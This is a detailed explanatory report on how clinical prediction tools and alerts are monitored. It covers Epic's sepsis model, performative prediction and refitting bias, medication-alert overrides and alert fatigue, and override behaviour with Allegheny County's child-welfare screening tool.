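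Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score before a chosen cut-off. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

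| Scores included | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a clinician had acted.

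Part of the fall occurs simply because less information exists early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the loss may therefore come from the earlier timing, although neither model was useful at the earlier cut-off. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model.

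The 2021 study excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff, so successful responses to alerts cannot explain its low AUROC. Kamran and colleagues included such hospitalisations and found a similar AUROC.

### A surge of alerts during COVID-19

A sharp change in the number of alerts is not enough to tell whether the scores are still accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. It compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled elective surgery. The share of patients with an alert on a given day therefore rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused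 its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

If the only change had been that patients without alerts left, the share would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the increase must come from sicker patients or from higher scores for similar patients. The study did not assess accuracy, so its results cannot distinguish between these causes. Even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

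### What the newer version predicts

Version 2 ranks patients better. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, just after each had started using version 2 for its alerts. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. But even though each site had adjusted the model to its own patients, one hospital would have needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and another a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

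Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, the AUROC was 0.89. They report that it was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis, and it held when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, which at Michigan was the earliest sign of treatment in 47% of sepsis hospitalisations. Version 2 probably depends less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did, though some dependence may remain.

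Dutta and colleagues also report an expected calibration error of 0.05, after dividing the scores by 100. That error is larger than the proportion of encounters that involved sepsis, which was 2.9%, and a model that gave everyone a 2.9% risk would have an error of zero. The scores are not designed as probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital that wants to monitor calibration first has to use its own records to convert the scores to probabilities.

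Measured performance also depends on whether an evaluation counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of version 2 for 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86. This method uses only scores from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but scores from the whole stay for everyone else. Testing every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an average AUROC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that switched between the two methods could mistake the difference for drift.

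### How a correct score comes to look too high

Suppose the scores of 100 flagged patients correspond to a 40% risk of sepsis, and 40 of them would in fact develop it without treatment. The alerts lead clinicians to give all 100 patients antibiotics, which halve the risk, so 20 develop sepsis. The monitoring team expected 40 cases and observed 20, so its observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5. On the log-odds scale, the scores appear too high by almost 1, even though they matched the risk patients would have faced without the alerts.

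The size of the apparent error depends on how many alerts clinicians follow. The table assumes that they choose whom to treat at random.

| Override rate | Patients treated | Sepsis cases | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 90 | 22 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 0.50 |

A hospital whose ratio fell from 0.75 to 0.55 might conclude that its model had drifted, when its clinicians had only begun to follow more alerts. Treatment can also hide real drift. If clinicians treat half of the patients and the untreated risk rises from 40% to 53%, 40 patients develop sepsis and the ratio is exactly 1, even though the scores now understate the untreated risk by 13 percentage points.

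Effective treatment also makes the alert appear to discriminate less well, because it brings flagged patients' risk closer to that of unflagged patients. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients who are not flagged and have a 5% risk. The AUROC calculated from flag status alone is 0.70 if nobody is treated and 0.61 if all the flagged patients are.

Some evidence suggests that alerts change outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found 19% lower mortality with alert systems across 18 studies. The true effect may be smaller, since greater attention to sepsis can lead hospitals to diagnose milder cases, which lowers average mortality without saving anyone. In the survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight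 real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Treatment that early could prevent some patients from ever meeting the definition.

Alerts can also distort the records in the opposite direction, making a score look more accurate than it is. The 2026 multicentre study applied Sepsis-3 so that a patient counted as septic only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can therefore add a sepsis diagnosis to the record of a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and version 2 replaced an existing alert without changing the workflow. The stable rates support this view but don't prove it, because prevented cases could offset added diagnoses.

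### Refitting on treated patients

A hospital that refits its model on these records can replace a correct score with one that endangers patients. After treatment, 20 of the 100 flagged patients developed sepsis, so the new model gives similar patients a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the model no longer flags them. Clinicians then stop giving these patients early treatment, and the sepsis rate returns to 40 in every 100. The next refit restores the 40% score, the alerts resume, and the cycle repeats.

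*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) explains that the more effective a model and its treatments are, the faster the model appears to degrade, and that refitting may be the wrong response. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) likewise warns that a model can deteriorate because its predictions influence its future training data. The updating methods developed for kidney models do not prevent this, because a statistical test would find strong evidence for the lower risk. That lower risk is correct for patients who receive treatment, but the hospital uses the score to decide who should receive it.

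Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse repeated refitting in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that successive scores can alternate between two values, as in the example, or settle at a value that already includes the score's own effect. The second outcome is possible when clinicians respond gradually instead of at a threshold. Suppose the share of patients they treat equals the stated risk p. The observed frequency of sepsis is then

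0.4 · (1 − p/2)

If the model initially predicts a 40% risk, the observed frequency is 32%. Refitting the model to predict 32% raises the observed frequency to 33.6%, and further refits converge on 33.3%. At that point the score equals the observed frequency, so the model would pass a calibration check even though it understates the untreated risk by almost seven percentage points.

Version 2 of Epic's model may have some of this bias too. All four health systems in the 2026 study had used version 1 for live alerts before they switched, and each had adjusted version 2 to its historical records. If those records came from the period when version 1 was in use, version 2 was adjusted to patients whose treatment version 1 had influenced. The size of the effect is unknown, but version 1's low accuracy suggests that it was small, since a more accurate alert would bias its successor more.

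### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* when using it changes what it predicts. For a model θ, write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when θ is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error. The *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

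A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying the first. Refitting on that data then leaves the model unchanged, as at 33.3% in the example. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is sufficiently smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In the gradual example, raising the score by ten points lowers the observed frequency by two points, so the errors shrink with each refit. A hard threshold violates the first condition because a tiny change in the score can switch treatment on or off for everyone.

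The score from either kind of model may not be the risk a clinician needs. In the threshold example, the score with the lowest mean squared error is 25%, the lowest score that still triggers treatment. This matches neither the 40% risk without treatment nor the 20% risk with it. A hospital therefore has to decide which risk the score should represent before choosing how to monitor it. For an alert that prompts treatment, the natural choice is the risk without that treatment.

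### Ways to recover the untreated risk

The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment has not changed. This works if, among patients with the same score, clinicians choose whom to treat independently of risk. But clinicians usually see signs of risk that the model does not. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flagged patients look ill and have a 60% risk, while the other 50 look well and have a 20% risk. Clinicians treat 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Of the 50 untreated patients, 14 develop sepsis, or 28%. The score of 40% is right for all 100 patients but looks too high when compared with the outcomes of the untreated patients alone.

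*Inverse probability weighting* corrects for this by giving more weight to untreated patients of a kind that clinicians usually treat. Each untreated patient counts as 1/(1 − e), where e is the probability of treatment for patients with the same recorded characteristics. Here e is 0.8 for patients who look ill and 0.2 for those who look well, so the weights are 5 and 1.25. The weighted number of cases is

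6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 40

out of a weighted total of 100 patients, which recovers the 40% risk.

The calculation works only if the hospital has recorded everything that affects both treatment and risk, including how ill the patient looked, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. If clinicians treated everyone who looked ill, there would be no untreated outcomes to weight for those patients. Even when both conditions hold, ten people supply half of the weighted total here, and the 50 untreated patients give about as much information as 32 equally weighted ones. Repeated scores make the calculation harder, because the hospital has to estimate the probability of treatment at each point in the stay, and treatment affects later vital signs and therefore later scores.

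Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) designed a monitoring method for such data in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*. Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so their average outcome is a poor guide to outcomes in patients with high scores. The method therefore checks performance among patients with similar characteristics, using a CUSUM chart whose limits adjust over time. It is valid if either treatment is unrelated to untreated risk among patients with the same recorded characteristics, or any hidden differences between treated and untreated patients stay constant.

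The second assumption lets a hospital detect a change without knowing the true risk. In the example, the ratio among untreated patients would stay at 0.7 as long as the score and the clinicians' habits stayed the same. But if clinicians began to treat every patient who looked ill, the ratio would fall to 0.5 with no change in the score, and the shift in overrides would look like calibration drift. Feng and colleagues' simulations also show that a model's decline can take longer to detect when clinicians trust the model too much. When they follow nearly every alert, there are few untreated patients whose outcomes could reveal an error.

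A hospital can avoid guessing how clinicians choose by withholding some alerts at random. This makes patients with and without alerts comparable, so their outcomes show both the risk without an alert and the alert's effect. The risk without an alert is not quite the untreated risk, because clinicians treat some patients on their own judgement. The method also works only if clinicians do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance, and if their experience with other alerts does not change how they care for patients whose alerts are withheld.

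Withholding alerts can lead to preventable illness. Estimating a 40% risk to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 patients without alerts. If the alert alone determined treatment, 20 of them would develop sepsis that an alert would have prevented. Withholding version 1's alerts at Michigan would have done much less harm, because it seldom identified a septic patient whom clinicians had not already treated in time. Randomisation is easiest to justify while an alert's benefit is uncertain. A silent trial before launch, like those at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, withholds every alert for a limited time and provides a baseline, but it cannot detect later drift. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study did not test both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

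The remaining option, which Lenert and colleagues recommend, is to model treatment explicitly. The hospital estimates how risk depends on both patient characteristics and treatment, then calculates the risk without treatment. This method uses data from treated patients as well, but it requires accurate treatment times, records of the factors behind each decision and a correct estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose clinicians treat 90 of the 100 flagged patients, chosen at random, and 22 of the 100 develop sepsis. If treatment halves the risk, the untreated risk is 22% / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 40%. If treatment lowers the risk by only 30%, the untreated risk is about 30%.

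In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng and colleagues (2024) compare six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts hospital readmission. Each procedure pairs one of three performance criteria with either observational or randomised data. The procedures differ in how quickly they detect a decline and which assumptions they need, so Feng and colleagues argue that a hospital should choose among them deliberately and document its choice.

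All these remedies need an outcome whose definition does not depend on treatment. A patient who never receives antibiotics cannot count as septic under the Sepsis-3 criteria in the 2026 multicentre study, so an analysis of untreated patients would miss any sepsis among them. Kamran and colleagues also accepted a definition based on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, and 228 of their 3,766 sepsis cases had no recorded sign of treatment. That definition can include patients whose symptoms have another cause, so a hospital using it would still need doctors to review a sample of the records.

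## Medication alerts: what a high override rate does and does not show

When a doctor enters a prescription in an electronic record, the software checks it and may interrupt with an alert. Interaction alerts warn that two drugs are dangerous together, and allergy alerts warn that the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug. Dose alerts warn that the dose is too high, or wrong for the patient's weight or kidney function. An override here means the doctor continues with the order unchanged.

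Unlike sepsis scores, most medication alerts come from fixed rules. If a database lists two drugs as interacting, any order that combines them can trigger the alert. Such a rule gives no probability, so there is no calibration to measure. The nearest equivalent is the share of alerts that warn of a real danger to the patient, which can also change over time, for instance when allergy lists go out of date. Medication alerts are useful here because researchers have studied their overrides since about 2000, longer than they have studied overrides of learned risk scores. These studies have also often asked experts whether the prescriber was right.

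### How often prescribers override

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of most types of alert, but only about a quarter of serious overdose alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025; preprint, not peer reviewed) calculates a pooled override rate of 80%.

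Fewer studies follow the rate over time. One study in the 2006 review found that the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites another, by Topaz and colleagues, in which prescribers overrode 86% of allergy alerts and the rate increased over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no significant trend, with an override rate between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024. These alerts concern common painkillers (NSAIDs) and patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly.

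A hospital's override rate can also change without any prescriber behaving differently, if the share of alerts going to each group of prescribers changes. In the painkiller study, family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52% of alerts, and inpatient prescribers overrode 14%. At those rates, a hospital where the first group received 40% of alerts and the second received 60% would have an overall override rate of 29%. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be 37%.

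The override rate also depends on what a study counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many prescribers who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same order again. The study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, but a simple log of responses would not show these overrides.

### What experts found when they reviewed overrides

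Experts judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's record and applying criteria agreed in advance. The table shows results from two large studies in Poly and colleagues' review, one of outpatient practices and the other of a 793-bed teaching hospital. Renal alerts recommend a change for patients with poor kidney function, and formulary alerts suggest a drug from the institution's preferred list.

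| Alert type | Outpatients: overridden | Outpatients: overrides appropriate | Inpatients: overrides appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Interaction | 60% | 12% | 62% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary | 85% | 57% | 83% |
| Age | 79% | 39% | 26% |
| Renal | 78% | 12% | 2% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy and renal alerts at almost the same rate, but they inappropriately overrode about 69 of every 100 renal alerts, compared with about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts. A hospital that monitored only the override rate would have missed this difference.

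Experts who use the same criteria usually agree (Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97), but different criteria can give very different answers. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as the outpatient study, and reports that 68% of overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. Its sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, which might have been expected to lower that percentage. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, so the difference probably reflects the criteria at least in part. A hospital that repeats such a review to look for drift has to use the same criteria each time.

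An inappropriate override exposes a patient to risk but may not cause harm. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Of the two studies that also assessed whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none. Even 0.8% could matter in a large system, since it would mean 80 preventable events for every 10,000 overrides.

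Poly and colleagues list five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased adverse events. One is Hsieh and colleagues' study of allergy alerts, but according to van der Sijs, none of the adverse events in that study was preventable. The link between inappropriate overrides and harm is therefore less certain than it appears from the list.

It is also unclear how much harm prescribers would prevent by following more alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that a prescriber would change an order. The odds ratio for the adverse interactions the alerts targeted was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, which includes both a substantial benefit and no benefit.

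### Three explanations for one override rate

A high override rate may mean that most alerts are wrong, that prescribers are too overloaded to respond properly, or that the alerts are right but prescribers have already dealt with the risk. The table shows how each of these could lead prescribers to override 90 of 100 alerts.

| Explanation | Alerts that identify a real risk | Real risks already dealt with | Orders changed | Overrides that leave a risk unaddressed |
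|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prescribers are overloaded | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Risk is already dealt with | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The remedy depends on why prescribers override the alerts. Wrong alerts call for better rules or better patient data, and overloaded prescribers need fewer interruptions. If prescribers have already dealt with the risk, the software should have a way to record this so that it does not repeat the alert.

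In two studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false positives. Evidence also suggests that prescribers override correct alerts because of what they know about the patient. In the painkiller study, they overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had used NSAIDs before but only 4% of alerts for other patients, although the genetic information was equally relevant to both groups. Prescribers may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, but earlier tolerance does not guarantee that a new dose or a longer course is safe.

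### Workload, repetition and fatigue

*Alert fatigue* usually means that prescribers stop responding properly because they receive too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens because prescribers have too much information to process at once or because they gradually stop noticing repeated alerts. The study followed 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York for three and a half years. It covered 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts and about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

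Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate in relative terms, such as 14% instead of 20%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no detectable difference. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These figures come largely from comparing clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that removing some reminders would make the same clinician accept more of the rest.

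The effects on drug alerts were harder to measure because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, and that rate could hardly fall further. About a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeats when they had overridden the alert the first time, and 58% when they had accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of uninformative alerts that add to overload. But the clinician has already considered a repeated alert for that patient, so the same results could also mean that the clinician has dealt with the risk. In either case, it would make sense to show fewer repeats unless the patient's condition has changed.

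The study tracked acceptance of six new reminders to test whether fatigue set in over time. Only acceptance of a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The others showed no steady decline. However, none of the six was a drug alert, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of other alerts a year, so they may have been fatigued before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite a contrary result, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

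Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation if prescribers overrode all types of alert at similar rates. In the outpatient study, the override rates in the table ranged from 29% to 85%. Interaction alerts did not have the highest override rate, but many of their overrides were inappropriate, so prescribers may have underestimated the risks of interactions. If so, explaining the severity of an interaction more clearly could help more than showing fewer alerts.

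### How far to trust recorded reasons

Many systems ask prescribers to choose a reason for an override from a short list. These reasons could in principle separate the three explanations. "Inaccurate warning" suggests a faulty rule, while "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before" suggest that the prescriber has considered the risk. But many overrides have no recorded reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where prescribers overrode 95% and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

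*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) checked one override reason against patients' records. Prescribers chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 (1%) of 26,501 overrides in the intensive care units of an American hospital. Two reviewers assessed the 93 of these 268 that concerned allergies, doses or interactions. They judged 40 of the 48 allergy overrides and 21 of the 30 dose overrides appropriate. One allergy alert warned about the heart drug amiodarone because staff had recorded a reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy.

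The reviewers judged none of the 15 overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. Their criteria made this result likely, because they counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of harm, however rare. The prescribers may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made the warning unnecessary. The override reason "inaccurate warning" was therefore useful for finding faulty allergy and dose alerts, but the hospital could not have relied on it to decide which interaction alerts to remove. The small number of such reports also would not have given a fair estimate of how many alerts were wrong, since only 22 of 493 prescribers ever chose that reason.

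When a prescriber overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor", the hospital can check whether they then ordered the relevant blood test or heart tracing and whether anyone acted on the result. O'Sullivan and colleagues find that, without that check, common reasons such as this one provide little information about alert fatigue.

### What response times and sampled reviews add

A short response time can show that a prescriber had no time to read an alert. Such evidence would be useful because, in one survey that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. But a prescriber can also have a good reason to quickly dismiss a repeated alert they recognize. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared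 when they opened a record for another purpose. Researchers have made little use of response times. Ray and colleagues found them in only 2 of 22 systematic reviews.

Expert review of a random sample is slower but gives a better indication of whether the patient was left at risk. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes, though they say this measure still needs testing. It requires reviewing accepted alerts as well as overrides, because a prescriber who follows a wrong alert can cancel a drug that the patient needs.

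Detecting drift requires a fairly large sample. If the share of appropriate overrides fell from 60% to 50%, a hospital would need to review nearly 400 overrides in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Reviewers can still identify a badly designed rule from a smaller sample, especially if they examine each alert type separately. Reviewing overrides cannot reveal dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert.

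### Alerts filtered or generated by learned models

Hospitals can try to reduce overrides by using a learned model to decide which alerts to show, but a lower override rate is weak evidence that such a filter works. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' overrides fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. If the hospital had started with 1,000 alerts and pharmacists had accepted 70, removing 500 that they always overrode would have left 70 acceptances among 500 alerts. The override rate would have fallen to 86% even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before.

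Recent learned systems produce few alerts. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, MedGuard, which compares prescriptions with patients' diagnoses, generated alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group. Doctors could also accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so an acceptance did not always mean they had corrected a dangerous prescription. The same paper reports that another system, MedAware, had an alert rate of 0.4% and an acceptance rate of 43% on a hospital ward.

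*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the use of MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware generated almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the second figure means changes per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 90%. Some of the lost changes may have prevented harm, but the comparison does not measure this. In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, 68% of MedAware's alerts would not have come from the existing system, and reviewers judged 80% of a sample clinically valid. A learned model such as MedAware may therefore find risks that fixed rules miss, as well as reducing the number of alerts.

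Training data affects which alerts a filter hides. A model trained to hide alerts that prescribers usually override would treat the outpatient study's allergy and renal alerts almost alike, although 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the renal ones were. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, had already questioned whether it was safe to suppress alerts for several of the reasons given. Training on expert judgements would avoid copying prescribers' mistakes, but experts would have to review many more cases.

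Missed harm is the hardest result to measure. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, two pharmacists checked every prescription on selected days and found no missed cases. The validation periods lasted only one to five days and included few prescriptions that needed a correction, so the confidence intervals were wide. According to the paper, such short periods also may not capture drift or changes in how prescribers respond. A hospital could collect better evidence by running a filter silently beside its existing alerts and having experts regularly review a random sample of the alerts the filter would have hidden.

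## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: overrides of wrong scores

For more than a year, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display wrong risk scores for some families. Researchers later compared these with recalculated scores to check whether staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. To find out whether prescribers were right to override medication alerts, researchers had instead needed experts to judge each case afterwards.

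### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county's hotline receives reports of suspected abuse or neglect, known as referrals. State law requires the county to investigate some, such as those alleging physical or sexual abuse. For the rest, which include reports of neglect and truancy, staff decide whether to investigate (*screen in*) or not (*screen out*). Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide.

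*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version. One model estimated the probability that a child would be placed outside the home, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. Both used county records on the people named in the referral, including records of earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits and criminal justice involvement. The tool sorted the probabilities into twenty bands and displayed the highest band that any child in the referral reached on either model. The score is therefore a rank, and a score of 20 does not mean a 20% risk. To check calibration, the county has to use the underlying probabilities.

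The tool labelled a referral a mandatory screen-in if any child in it had a placement score of 18 or more. A supervisor could still screen the referral out after documenting the reasons, and this section calls that decision an override. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) adds that caseworkers assessed each referral and recommended a decision before they ran the tool. The supervisor then saw the report and the score and made the final decision.

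### A fault that displayed wrong scores

The fault lay in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero for counts and yes/no indicators that should have been higher. Some other mismatches arose because the facts of a case changed, such as when staff later identified a different adult as the perpetrator. Most displayed scores were equal to or very close to the correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded referrals without a score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those linked to open investigations. This left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children. Staff took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in.

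Staff screened in 66% of the referrals that the tool displayed as mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the mandatory label was wrong, they screened in 57% and overrode 43%.

Staff corrected more clearly for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among the referrals that staff screened in, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those with a higher correct score and 15% of the others. When a referral should have been a mandatory screen-in, staff screened it in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, staff corrected for the error only in the highest band.

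If staff had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have screened in referrals with the same score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers used other information and partly corrected the errors. The county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) cites the result as evidence that staff find the tool helpful without relying on it too much.

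### Whether workers noticed the errors

Caseworkers could correct a score without realising it was wrong. The fault affected the queries that fed the model but not the family's records, which caseworkers could read along with the details of the call. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A caseworker who first assessed the family soundly would often reach the right decision whatever score the tool displayed. If the records themselves had been wrong, the caseworker's assessment would probably have been wrong too.

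This difference matters little to the family, but the county can fix a fault only if someone recognises it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found this fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that the display might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

The fault was also more likely to affect families with more on record, because a query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero. Workers who take a long record seriously would have investigated more of these families anyway.

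In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A low score can hardly have encouraged workers to investigate, so these referrals must have differed in some way that the correct score did not capture. Workers might handle random errors less well.

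The follow-up also found signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. A wrong mandatory label was associated with about twice the odds of a screen-in, enough to raise a 40% chance to 58%. When staff investigated wrongly labelled referrals, the odds that the county offered services or reopened a case were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Neither result was statistically significant at the study's 1% threshold.

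### Small errors and gradual drift

Because the fault affected only some families, workers could see when a score clearly didn't fit a family's record. Gradual calibration drift may give them no such clue. If the risk of removal fell by a quarter for every family, the ranking of families would stay the same and no single record would contradict its score. Overrides also couldn't concentrate on the wrongly scored referrals, because every referral would be wrongly scored. Staff could learn of the change only from outcomes, which would take two years to observe in full because the tool predicts removal over that period.

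The 2020 study does not show whether workers can correct errors of one or two points. It groups displayed scores into wide bands, and its most striking result concerns placement scores that were more than 12 points too low.

Research in Douglas County, Colorado, suggests that staff might not respond to small errors at all. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. If scores drifted within that middle range, decisions and override rates would probably change little.

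### Racial disparities with and without staff

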